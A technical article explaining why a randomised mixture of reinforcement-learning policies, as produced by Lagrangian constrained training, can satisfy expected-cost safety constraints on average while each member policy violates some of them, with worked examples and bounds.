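# Why a randomised mixture of policies can meet safety constraints on average while violating them in every policy it contains

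## What does it mean for a policy to meet a safety constraint on average?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends on the action and partly on chance. An episode is a sequence of steps from a starting state to an end point. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state, and randomised otherwise. Training is a search for a policy with a high expected reward, which is the total reward per episode averaged over all random outcomes.

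A designer who also wants to prevent harm could subtract a penalty from the reward, but would then have to decide beforehand how many deliveries a collision is worth. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often measure harm separately instead. The agent incurs a cost, for example for each second that a delivery robot spends close to a staircase, and the designer sets a threshold, the maximum acceptable cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists a limit on the expected total cost among the most popular ways to formulate a safety requirement.

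Many training methods return a collection of policies, from which the agent picks one at random. These methods guarantee only that the expected cost, taken over this choice and all other chance events, stays below the threshold. Individual policies may exceed the threshold, and with two or more constraints, every policy may violate at least one. How much protection such a guarantee offers depends on what is being averaged over.

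### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of an agent's task: the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more costs, each with its own threshold. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, Cᵢ(π) for its expected total of cost i, and αᵢ for the threshold on that cost. The problem is then:

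maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ αᵢ for every i = 1, …, m

The difference Cᵢ(π) − αᵢ is the violation of constraint i. It is positive when the policy breaks the constraint and negative when the policy has slack, meaning it leaves some of the allowance unused. Each constraint has its own inequality, so a policy cannot make up for too much time near the staircase by using little battery power. Some versions of the model give later steps less weight than earlier ones, but this doesn't affect anything below.

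### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Suppose that an agent makes a single decision between a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1, and an idle action, with reward 0 and cost 0. The constraint is that expected cost must not exceed 0.2. There are only two deterministic policies. Taking the risky action violates the constraint, and idling satisfies it but gives no reward. A policy that takes the risky action with probability 0.2 has an expected cost of 0.2 and an expected reward of 0.2, which is the highest expected reward the constraint allows.

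Randomising is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process of this kind. As Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) recall in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and one can find it by working backwards from the end of the episode and choosing the best action in each state. Under a cost limit, choosing state by state can fail, because any allowance the policy uses in one state is unavailable in the others.

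Not much randomness is needed, though. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a theorem of Feinberg and Shwartz: with a fixed starting state, one constraint, and the same discount rate for reward and cost, some optimal policy chooses at random in at most one state, between only two actions. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a related result of Feinberg and Rothblum in which the random choice happens at the start of the episode. For a class of problems in which the process eventually ends, an optimal solution with W constraints is to draw at random from W + 1 deterministic policies, each of which differs from the next in exactly one state. In the two-action example, the draw selects "always risky" with probability 0.2 and "always idle" with probability 0.8.

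### Drawing a policy and drawing an action

A mixture is a probability distribution over whole policies. The agent draws one policy at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, whereas a single randomised policy draws a new action at each state. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, call the first an "episodic mixture" and the second a "step mixture". Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, call mixtures "mixing policies".

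When an episode consists of one decision, a single randomised policy and a mixture of policies with the same action probabilities behave identically. They can differ when the agent faces the same choice several times. Suppose an episode has ten decisions, each risky action has a cost of 1, and the threshold on the total cost is 2. A single randomised policy that takes the risky action with probability 0.2 each time has an expected cost of 2. So does a mixture that draws "always risky" with probability 0.2 and "always idle" otherwise. Under the mixture, one episode in five has a cost of 10 and the rest have none. Under the single randomised policy, a cost of 10 occurs in about one in ten million episodes, and a cost of 5 or more in about 3% of them.

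The single randomised policy exceeds the cost threshold of 2 more often than the mixture does, in about 32% of episodes compared with 20%. However, the mixture's bad episodes are foreseeable. Once the agent has drawn "always risky", anyone who inspects that policy can work out before the first step that its expected cost is five times the threshold. The single policy starts every episode with an expected cost of 2.

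*Safe to Stop?* (2026) applies mixtures to software agents for medical diagnosis, which must decide when they have enough information to stop. The designers choose from a finite grid of stopping rules, but there may be no single rule in the grid that achieves the desired balance of error risk and coverage (the share of cases the agent decides) at the lowest cost. They therefore assign weights to several rules, and the agent uses these weights to draw a new rule at random for each episode. If it drew one rule and kept it for all the test episodes, their results would all depend on that single draw and, according to the paper, its statistical test of the error rate would no longer be valid.

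### The occupancy measure

Most of the theory of mixtures relies on the fact that a policy's expected total cost and expected total reward are linear in its occupancy measure. The occupancy measure of a policy π is the set of numbers q(s, a; π), where q(s, a; π) is the expected number of times per episode that the agent is in state s and takes action a there. If action a in state s costs c(s, a), the expected total cost is the sum of q(s, a; π) · c(s, a) over all states and actions, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Replacing c(s, a) with the reward for taking action a in state s gives the expected total reward.

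Now let a mixture D draw policy πⱼ with probability wⱼ. Its visits to each state and action are the weighted average of its members' visits, and so, with the unlabelled sums running over states and actions:

C(D) = Σ q(s, a; D) c(s, a) = Σⱼ wⱼ Σ q(s, a; πⱼ) c(s, a) = Σⱼ wⱼ C(πⱼ)

The cost of a mixture is the weighted average of its members' costs. Its violation, meaning its cost minus the threshold, is therefore the weighted average of its members' violations, so members below the threshold offset members above it.

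Averaging the policies' action probabilities is not generally equivalent to mixing the policies because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the occupancy measure is not a linear function of those probabilities. For example, a robot in a two-step episode first either enters a corridor or waits outside. If it enters, it then either speeds, which incurs a cost of 1, or stops. A bold policy enters and speeds, while a cautious policy waits outside but would stop if it were in the corridor. An even mixture of the two has an expected cost of 0.5, because half of all episodes follow the bold policy from start to finish. A single policy with the averaged probabilities enters half the time and, once inside, speeds half the time, so its expected cost is 0.25. The averaged policy is safer in this example, but if stopping in the corridor incurred the cost instead of speeding, its expected cost would still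 be 0.25 and the mixture's would be zero.

### What the average runs over

An expected cost may be an average over the chance events of one episode, the situations in which episodes start, the policies in a mixture, or the rounds of training. The standard CMDP constraint averages over chance events and starting situations for one fixed policy. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, their work on humanoid robots and drones. Their expectation covers the starting states, the policy's random actions, and the environment's random responses.

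Even for one policy and one starting state, some episodes can be bad while the average over chance events meets the constraint. An expected cost of 0.2 can mean no cost in four episodes out of five and a cost of 1 in the fifth. A designer concerned with how often things go wrong can use a chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues show that the expected number of steps in unsafe states is at least as large as this probability, so a limit on the expected number also limits the probability. A limit on the probability does not hold the expected number to the same value. A robot that gets stuck in a danger zone for ten steps in 5% of its episodes has a probability of 0.05 and an expected count of 0.5. An even stricter constraint requires the total cost to stay within the threshold with probability one, which *Saute RL* (2022)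 describes as "much stronger" than a constraint on the average.

Averaging over starting situations can also hide a high expected cost in one of them. Suppose that the delivery robot starts nine out of ten episodes in an open hall, where its expected cost is 0.1, and the rest beside the staircase, where its expected cost is 1. The average is 0.19, so the policy meets a threshold of 0.2 even though its expected cost beside the staircase is five times the threshold. Efroni and colleagues and Li and colleagues avoid this averaging by assuming that every episode begins in the same state.

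When the solution may be a mixture of policies, the average also covers the policies in it. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*, Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to allocate storage containers in a warehouse. They average the expected episode total over starting states, then over the policies in the mixture, and only then compare it with each constraint's threshold. They note that individual policies may therefore violate the constraints.

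The extra average is easy to overlook because "policy" can mean either a single policy or the random mixture. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the algorithm begins its first episode by choosing at random between a known safe policy and a newly computed one. The safe policy gets enough weight to keep the average within every threshold, and the proof concludes that the executed policy is safe. This is correct for the mixture, but it does not show that the new policy is safe on its own. Li and colleagues say explicitly that the same is true of their algorithm EpsMix, where the constraint is a floor on expected reward instead of a ceiling on cost. The drawn policy may fall below the floor, and the guarantee holds only on average over the draw.

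An average over rounds of training is used to assess a learning process. The learner tries one policy after another, and the analyst adds up their violations. Safe early rounds can then offset unsafe later ones. Li and colleagues describe methods that build up slack by following a reliable baseline policy in early episodes, then use it for risky exploration. They reject this for their own setting, since a robot that is learning to walk should not damage itself in any episode. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) warns that the learner may also swing back and forth around a safe policy, with heavy violations on one side. The average over rounds is often the same as the average over policies, because mixtures are commonly built by giving equal weight to the policies from all the rounds.

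### The Lagrangian

Most of the methods that produce mixtures turn the constrained problem into one with prices. A multiplier λᵢ, which is zero or positive, is the price for each unit of violation of constraint i. The Lagrangian of a mixture D is its expected reward minus the multipliers times the violations:

L(D, λ) = R(D) − Σᵢ λᵢ (Cᵢ(D) − αᵢ)

Sengupta and colleagues treat this as a two-player game in which a learner chooses the mixture to maximise L and a regulator chooses the multipliers to minimise it. Chen and colleagues minimise a quantity instead of maximising a reward, so their formula adds the violations, weighted by the multipliers. The learner then minimises the result and the regulator maximises it.

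In the one-decision example, a multiplier of 0.5 gives the risky action a Lagrangian of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Idling gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because it leaves 0.2 of the allowance unused and the formula rewards unused allowance at the same rate as it penalises excess. The learner therefore does best to take the risk. At a multiplier of 2, the risky action gets −0.6 and idling gets 0.4, so the learner does best to idle.

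A weighted reward with fixed multipliers cannot simply replace the constraints. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this with a monitoring task, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third region. For all but one setting of the two multipliers, the policies that maximise the weighted reward look nothing like the optimal policy. At the one remaining setting, every policy scores equally well, including those that never visit the required regions. The methods that return mixtures adjust the multipliers from round to round.

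## How can a mixture pass when every policy in it fails?

Suppose that a delivery robot can cross a hall by a left, a middle or a right route. The left route runs through one danger zone and the right route through another. The middle route avoids both but takes longer, so it has a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. Going left means one minute in the left zone, going right means one minute in the right zone, and the designer allows an expected half-minute per episode in each. Each route is a deterministic policy. A fair coin toss between left and right makes a mixture, with the expected values in the last row:

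| Policy | Reward | Cost, left zone | Cost, right zone | Violation, left zone | Violation, right zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Even mixture of left and right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture meets both limits exactly, even though each policy in it spends twice the allowed time in one of the zones. In the left zone, the left policy's excess is offset by the allowed time that the right policy doesn't use, and the reverse happens in the right zone.

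This even mixture of left and right is also the only optimal solution to the designer's problem. If a mixture of the three routes includes the middle one with probability p, its expected reward is 1 − 0.2p, which is highest when p = 0. Left and right then share all the probability, and each must get exactly half because neither can have more without breaking its limit. The middle route satisfies both constraints, but the optimal mixture excludes it because its reward is 0.2 lower.

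How much this matters depends on how often the coin is tossed. If the robot tosses it before each of 1,000 episodes, it spends about 500 minutes in each zone, the total each limit allows over those episodes. That may be good enough if the concern is wear on the floor. If an engineer tosses the coin once and installs the chosen policy, the robot spends 1,000 minutes in one zone and none in the other.

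Engineers have reasons to prefer deploying a single policy. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) lists two drawbacks of running a mixture of all the policies from training: the operator has to store every policy and keep sampling from the collection. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, assume that safety-critical applications use a single policy, which should itself satisfy the constraints.

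### Why the two dangers need separate limits

Sengupta and colleagues describe a similar case informally. Their states fall into a safe region, a left region and a right region, and a mixture that alternates between left and right appears to meet the constraints "due to cancellation". Whether anything cancels depends on the costs, which they do not specify. If one cost counts every minute in either danger region, going left and going right each cost 1, and so does any mixture of the two. With a threshold of 0.5, neither policy has slack to offset the other's excess, so the mixture fails too.

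Separate limits create the slack, because a policy that stays out of the left zone uses none of the left allowance. A signed quantity can also create slack. Suppose the designer wants the robot's average sideways displacement from the centre line to be at most 0.2 metres in either direction. A path one metre to the left has a displacement of −1, a path one metre to the right has +1, and an even mixture averages zero. The 0.2-metre limit is two constraints, one on the displacement and one on its negative, and each path satisfies one and violates the other.

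A mixture can contain much worse policies when the constrained quantity is signed than when it is a non-negative cost. Paths that stray a kilometre to each side also average zero, because their deviations cancel. In the three-route example, time in the danger zone is never negative, so a left route that spent five minutes there could have a probability of at most 0.1. At that probability, it would contribute 0.5 to the average, which is the whole limit.

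The same pattern appears when constraints set minimum requirements. In the monitoring task from *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and it can travel between them only through a third region, the hub. A deterministic policy always takes the same exit from the hub, so it fails because in the long run it spends no time in at least one of the two regions. A mixture of two deterministic policies can still pass. With probability 2/3, the agent shuttles between the hub and the first region, and with probability 1/3 it settles in the second region. On average, it spends a third of its time in each of the three regions. This matches the optimum, which a single randomised policy also achieves by choosing with equal probability between the two moves available in each region.

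A mixture can meet every constraint even when each policy in it fails nearly all of them. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) sets a minimum expected reward for each group of people a policy affects, and allows the solution to be a mixture. In a problem of this form with ten groups and a minimum of 0.1, each of ten policies might give a reward of 1 to a different group and nothing to the other nine. Mixing the policies equally gives every group an expected reward of exactly 0.1, so the mixture passes even though each policy fails nine of the ten constraints.

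### With one constraint, some member always passes

A mixture cannot consist entirely of failures if there is only one constraint. Let the mixture D draw policy πⱼ with probability wⱼ, and suppose that its cost C(D) is at most α. If every member cost more than α, then

C(D) = Σⱼ wⱼ C(πⱼ) > Σⱼ wⱼ α = α

which contradicts the assumption. At least one member therefore costs α or less. The proof uses nothing except the averaging of costs, so it also holds for signed quantities. If the mixture itself misses the threshold by a small amount ε, as it may after a limited number of training rounds, some member misses it by no more than ε.

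With two constraints, the same argument applies to each, but the member that satisfies one may violate the other. In the three-route example, the right route satisfies only the limit on the left zone, and the left route satisfies only the limit on the right zone.

*On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) shows that the earlier result on the size of optimal mixtures also holds for discounted problems. With one constraint, some optimal mixture therefore has at most two policies, so finding the passing one need not take long.

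However, a mixture may only rarely select the policy that passes. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and a mixture selects a policy with a cost of 0.201 in 99% of episodes and one with a cost of 0.1 in the remaining 1%. The average cost is 0.19999, so the mixture passes, even though the policy it almost always selects slightly exceeds the threshold.

The member that meets the threshold may also be useless. In the two-action example from the previous section, the best mixture draws "always risky" one time in five and earns an expected reward of 0.2. Its only safe member is "always idle", which earns nothing. Raising the reward for the risky action to 1,000 would raise the mixture's expected reward to 200, but the safe member would still earn nothing.

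*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a comparable example from outside reinforcement learning. The task is to sort people into two classes under demographic parity, which requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. Only two deterministic classifiers in the example satisfy this rule, one that accepts everybody and one that accepts nobody, and each has an error of 1/2. A classifier that randomises some of its decisions also satisfies the rule and has an error of 3/8.

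The one-constraint result does not prevent this because a useful member must both stay below the cost threshold and earn about as much reward as the mixture, which means at least 0.2. "Always risky" meets only the reward requirement, and "always idle" meets only the cost requirement. With reward as a second requirement, even a problem with a single safety constraint has the same structure as the three routes.

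### With m constraints, some member stays within m times every limit

When there are several constraints, no member may satisfy all of them, but the members cannot all be arbitrarily bad either. Suppose that there are m constraints, that all costs are zero or positive, and that all thresholds are positive. For each policy, divide each cost by its threshold and add up the results:

S(π) = C₁(π)/α₁ + C₂(π)/α₂ + … + Cₘ(π)/αₘ

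A ratio of 1 means that the policy uses exactly its allowance, and a ratio of 3 means that it uses three times as much. Because costs average linearly over a mixture, so does S. If the mixture meets every constraint, each of its m ratios is at most 1, and therefore

Σⱼ wⱼ S(πⱼ) = C₁(D)/α₁ + … + Cₘ(D)/αₘ ≤ m

We can treat S as a single cost with threshold m. By the one-constraint result, some member has S(π) ≤ m. The ratios in the sum are all non-negative, so each is at most S(π), and that member satisfies Cᵢ(π) ≤ m αᵢ for every constraint i.

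In the three-route example, m is 2 and each threshold is 0.5, so the result guarantees that at least one member spends at most one minute in each zone. Each member spends exactly one minute in one zone, so the factor of 2 cannot be improved in general for two constraints.

The same construction works for any number of constraints. Suppose there are ten policies and ten constraints, each constraint with a threshold of 0.1. Each policy has a cost of 1 on a different constraint and 0 on the other nine. The even mixture has an expected cost of 0.1 on every constraint, so it passes all ten, but each policy has a cost of ten times the threshold on one constraint.

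Mastin, Jaillet and Chin (2014) find the same structure in a different problem in *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*. A player picks one of k items, and there are k possible scenarios. In each scenario, a different item costs 1 and the rest cost nothing. Any fixed choice costs 1 in its worst scenario, but a uniformly random choice has an expected cost of 1/k in every scenario. By averaging over scenarios, they prove that randomising can never reduce the worst expected regret by more than a factor of k. Regret here is the cost minus the lowest possible cost in the same scenario.

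In their model, an adversary chooses the scenario knowing the player's probabilities but not which item the player has drawn. An adversary who knew the item would give it a loss of 1 every time. Someone who inspects a policy after the draw has the same advantage, because they can check it against the constraint on which it does worst.

The factor m comes from adding up ratios that may be very uneven. A policy that uses ten times its allowance on one constraint and nothing on the other nine has S = 10, as does a safe policy that uses exactly its allowance on all ten. Chassein and Goerigk (2016), in *On Scenario Aggregation to Approximate Robust Optimization Problems*, use a similar pair of routes to show how much averaging can lose when the goal is a low worst-case cost over K scenarios. One route costs K in a single scenario and nothing in the others, while the other costs 1 in every scenario.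 Both cost 1 on average, so a method that minimises the average may choose either.

They also ran the averaging method on 1,000 randomly generated route problems with 16 scenarios each. The chosen routes were much closer to the best worst case than the theoretical factor of 16 suggests. This is some reason to think the factor m is also a worst case, but random routes are weak evidence about the policies a training algorithm collects, because the algorithm chooses each policy in response to earlier violations.

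A designer who cares more about one constraint can distribute the excess differently by choosing positive weights v₁, …, vₘ that add up to 1 and multiplying each ratio by its weight before adding. The weighted sum averages at most 1 over the mixture, so some member keeps every cost Cᵢ within αᵢ/vᵢ. With two constraints and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this member uses at most 1.25 times the first allowance and at most 5 times the second. Other weights may lead to other members. These bounds don't limit how low the reward can be, so the member may earn very little.

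Costs must be non-negative because otherwise the average can be zero however large the excess, as the sideways displacement example shows. Thresholds must be positive so that one can divide by them, but a threshold of zero is the easiest case. Non-negative costs average zero only if they are all zero, so if a mixture meets a complete ban exactly, every policy it can draw meets the ban too. This does not hold if the average is only close to zero, because an average cost of 0.001 can come from a policy with a cost of 1 that the agent draws once in a thousand episodes.

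### How many members can be far over a limit?

The results so far guarantee that the mixture contains a tolerable policy, but that helps little if the agent usually draws a different one. Markov's inequality limits the probability of a bad draw. If a quantity is never negative and its average is at most α, the probability that it is at least k times α is at most 1/k, because a larger probability would by itself push the average above α.

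This means that if a mixture meets its constraints, at most half of the draws can give a policy with twice the allowed cost on a particular constraint, and at most one in ten can give a policy with ten times the allowed cost. If the mixture gives every round of training equal weight, the same limits apply to the share of rounds with such policies. Both examples reach these limits. In the three-route example, half of the draws give a policy with twice the allowed cost for the left zone, and in the ten-policy example, one in ten draws gives a policy with ten times the allowed cost on constraint 1.

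The bound on the probability of a bad draw weakens as constraints are added, because different policies can violate different constraints. With m constraints, the probability of drawing a policy that uses at least k times its allowance on any of them is at most m/k. For ten constraints and k = 10, this bound is 1, and every draw in the ten-policy example does give such a policy. Lowering the bound to 5% requires k = 200, but most violations a designer would worry about are smaller than that.

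Markov's inequality is also weak for small excesses, allowing up to 99% of draws to exceed a limit by about 1%. Longer training does not help, since a mixture of a million policies may use its full allowance just as a mixture of two may. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* notes that breaches above a given size need not become rare when the total of signed violations grows slowly. They do become rare if the total of the positive parts alone grows slowly, because slack in one round then cannot offset a breach in another.

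## Why does training produce such mixtures?

A common way of training under constraints produces the mixture of left and right routes without anyone choosing it. The method adjusts the penalties for violating the constraints until violations balance out over many rounds, then returns the policies from all the rounds together.

### Training as a repeated game

In each round, the learner finds a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the current multipliers. Game theorists call this a best response. The regulator, which is just an update rule in the training program, then compares the policy's costs with the thresholds and changes each multiplier in proportion to the violation:

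new λᵢ = λᵢ + η (Cᵢ(π) − αᵢ), or zero if the result is negative

The step size η controls how fast the multipliers change. Breaking a constraint raises the penalty for violating it in the next round, and leaving slack lowers that penalty. Most methods also cap the sum of the multipliers at some number B.

The multipliers stay fixed during each round, so the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The program can subtract the costs, weighted by the multipliers, from the reward at every step and pass the result to any standard algorithm. The learner therefore never needs to randomise within a round, even if solving the constrained problem requires randomising.

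### The two-action example, round by round

In the two-action example, where the cost threshold is 0.2, the Lagrangian is 1 − 0.8λ for the risky action and 0.2λ for idling. The two are equal at λ = 1. Below that price the learner takes the risk, and above it the learner idles. With a step size of 0.1, a risky round raises the multiplier by 0.08 and an idle round lowers it by 0.02. Starting from 0.99, training runs as follows:

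| Round | Multiplier | Lagrangian, risky | Lagrangian, idle | Learner's choice | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.208 | 0.198 | Risky | +0.8 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.144 | 0.214 | Idle | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.160 | 0.210 | Idle | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.176 | 0.206 | Idle | −0.2 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.192 | 0.202 | Idle | −0.2 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.208 | 0.198 | Risky | +0.8 |

The cycle then repeats for ever. The learner is risky once in five rounds, so giving every round equal weight produces the optimal mixture.

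Training never produces the single policy that takes the risk with probability 0.2. At any multiplier other than 1, one of the two deterministic policies scores highest, and at exactly 1 all policies score the same, as in the monitoring task. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1 but does not change the pattern, because a risky round still moves the multiplier four times as far as an idle one. Some methods change the game to damp these oscillations.

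The multiplier is in effect a running total of signed violations. As long as it stays above zero and below the cap, every round adds η times that round's violation, and so

sum of violations over T rounds = (final multiplier − initial multiplier) / η

If the multiplier stays within a fixed range, so does the sum of the violations, and the average violation over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Suppose training starts from a multiplier of zero instead of 0.99. The learner is then risky for the first 13 rounds, until the multiplier passes 1, and afterwards repeats the same five-round cycle. After 1,000 rounds the multiplier is still about 1, so the violations add up to about 10 and the mixture exceeds the threshold by about 0.01. After 10,000 rounds it exceeds the threshold by about 0.001, even though the policies in the later rounds are no safer than those in the earlier ones.

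### The three-route example, round by round

With two constraints, the same process can produce a mixture of policies that all fail. Write λ₁ for the price of exceeding the limit in the left zone and λ₂ for the right zone. The Lagrangians of the three routes are:

- left: 1 − 0.5λ₁ + 0.5λ₂
- right: 1 + 0.5λ₁ − 0.5λ₂
- middle: 0.8 + 0.5λ₁ + 0.5λ₂

Both multipliers start at zero, so the left and right routes are each worth 1 and the middle route is worth 0.8. Suppose the learner goes left first. With a step size of 0.1, the violation of +0.5 in the left zone raises λ₁ to 0.05, while λ₂ stays at zero because it cannot be negative. The right route is now worth 1.025, the left 0.975 and the middle 0.825, so the learner goes right. This raises λ₂ to 0.05 and returns λ₁ to zero. The learner then goes left again, and continues to alternate between the two routes forever.

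The middle route beats the left route only if λ₁ is above 0.2, and it beats the right route only if λ₂ is above 0.2. The learner therefore prefers the middle route only when both multipliers are above 0.2, but each round on the left or right raises one and lowers the other, unless the other is already at zero. Starting with higher multipliers only delays the outcome. From (0.28, 0.28), the learner takes the middle route twice, which lowers both multipliers to 0.18, and then alternates between left and right as before.

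Training is working correctly when this happens. After any even number of rounds starting from (0, 0), it has found the exact optimal mixture, yet the learner has never tried the one safe route.

### What "no regret" means

These examples are small enough to follow by hand, but the general theory relies on the regulator's update rule having a property called no regret. The regulator's regret is the sum of the Lagrangian over all rounds, minus the lowest sum that any fixed multipliers would have given against the same policies. An update rule has no regret if the regret divided by the number of rounds tends to zero. The total regret may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

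In the five-round cycle above, the Lagrangian averages 0.208. Since the violations add up to zero, any fixed multiplier would have given an average of 0.2. The average regret is therefore 0.008.

The update rule in both examples is a form of online gradient descent, for which Sengupta and colleagues use a standard regret bound. Let W be the largest distance between two permitted sets of multipliers and G the largest possible size of the list of violations. With a step size of W/(G√T), the total regret after T rounds is at most WG√T. In the two-action example with a cap of 2, W is 2 and G is 0.8. For 625 rounds, the step size is therefore 0.1 and the bound on average regret is 0.064, eight times the actual figure.

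*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) analyses a different rule for a player with n options whose losses lie between 0 and 1. Every option starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the player chooses an option with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies each option's weight by a factor that is smaller the more that option would have lost. After T rounds, the average regret is at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T. For ten options, this bound is about 0.24 after 100 rounds and 0.022 after 10,000.

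### Why the averaged strategies are near-minimax

Freund and Schapire show that if one player has no regret and the other always gives a best response, the averages of their strategies approximately solve the game. They use this to give a short proof of von Neumann's minmax theorem. According to the theorem, in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, it makes no difference who commits to a strategy first, provided that both may randomise. (Their "learner" is the player with no regret, which corresponds to the regulator here.)

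For constrained training, let πₜ be the policy and λₜ the multipliers in round t. Let D̄ be the mixture that draws each of the T policies with probability 1/T, λ̄ the average multipliers, and v the average of L(πₜ, λₜ) over the rounds. Suppose the regulator's average regret is at most δ and each πₜ falls at most ε short of a best response.

1. Take any fixed multipliers λ. Because the Lagrangian is linear in the mixture, L(D̄, λ) is the average of L(πₜ, λ) over the rounds. The regret bound says that no fixed multipliers could have brought this average below v − δ. So L(D̄, λ) ≥ v − δ.
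2. Take any fixed mixture D. Because the Lagrangian is also linear in the multipliers, L(D, λ̄) is the average of L(D, λₜ) over the rounds. In each round, D scores at most ε more than πₜ did. So L(D, λ̄) ≤ v + ε.
3. Both results hold for the averages themselves. Setting λ = λ̄ in step 1 and D = D̄ in step 2 shows that L(D̄, λ̄) lies between v − δ and v + ε.
4. If the learner switches from D̄ to another mixture, the Lagrangian rises to v + ε at most, a gain of no more than δ + ε. If the regulator switches from λ̄ to other multipliers, the Lagrangian falls to v − δ at least, which is again a gain of no more than δ + ε.

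The pair (D̄, λ̄) is therefore near-minimax with a gap of ν = δ + ε. In the five-round cycle, the average multiplier is 1.03. At that value, the learner could gain 0.006 by always idling, and the regulator could gain nothing. In the three-route example, each average multiplier is 0.025, and neither side can gain anything.

A small gap also means that the mixture nearly meets its constraints. Let V be the largest violation of D̄, and let R* be the reward of the best mixture that meets every constraint. That mixture has no positive violations, so its Lagrangian is at least R* at any prices, and L(D̄, λ̄) is at least R* − ν. If the regulator puts the whole cap B on the constraint that D̄ violates most, the Lagrangian becomes R(D̄) − BV. Since the regulator can gain at most ν, this is at least R* − 2ν, and so

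BV ≤ R(D̄) − R* + 2ν

If some policy stays strictly below every threshold, a violation of V can raise the reward R(D̄) above R* by at most SV, where S is the sum of the optimal multipliers. It follows that V ≤ 2ν/(B − S) for any cap B above S. In the two-action example, S is 1, so with a cap of 2 the violation is at most twice the gap ν.

This argument concerns only averages over the rounds. The regret bound limits a sum over rounds, and linearity turns that bound into a statement about the mixture. For an individual round, we know only that the policy was nearly a best response to that round's multipliers, and a best response can be unsafe. In the two-action example, the best response at a multiplier of 0.99 has a cost of 1, five times the threshold. However long training lasts, the cost in each round is either 0 or 1, while the average approaches 0.2.

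### What the published guarantees cover

Two papers from 2019 brought this scheme to reinforcement learning with general-purpose algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) describes each policy by a list of expected quantities, such as the distance travelled and the probability of hitting a rock. Its algorithm searches for a mixture whose list lies in a target set. After T rounds, the distance between the mixture's list and that set is at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus a remainder, which depends on how well the learner solves each round and how accurately the program estimates the results. In the three-route example, the target set is the square in which both costs are between 0 and 0.5. The left route is the point (1, 0) and the right route is (0, 1), each 0.5 from the square. Their equal mixture is the midpoint (0.5, 0.5),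 which is a corner of the square, so its distance is zero.

In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) train policies from a fixed record of past behaviour. They enlarge the set of policies to include all mixtures and, to simplify the notation, use the same symbol for both sets. Their main theorem guarantees that "the policy returned" nearly meets every threshold, but this policy is a mixture. In one experiment, they train a simulated racing car with limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane, each set at 75% of the level of a driver trained without constraints. The returned mixture broke the braking limit in the early rounds and later met both limits. The results describe the mixture, so they don't show whether any single driver in it met both.

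*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* warns that any fixed policy in its mixture might violate the constraints badly, which matters to anyone who cares about a single episode. In its experiment, an agent moves around a network whose nodes belong to three groups, and each group must receive an average reward of at least 0.04 per step. The agent would earn the most reward by going to a node in the best-paid group and staying there. Within a few rounds, all three groups received the minimum, but this result is for the mixture, not for each policy in it.

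*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) works out how much data such methods need, assuming access to a simulator that can show what happens after any action in any state. It distinguishes "relaxed feasibility", which tolerates a small violation, from "strict feasibility", which tolerates none. To achieve strict feasibility, the algorithm trains against a slightly tighter threshold, so that the remaining errors stay within the real limit. This requires more data, particularly if even the safest policy only narrowly meets the limit. However, the algorithm returns a policy drawn uniformly from all the training rounds, and the guarantee is for that mixture. In the two-action example, a mixture that draws "always risky" one time in five satisfies strict feasibility.

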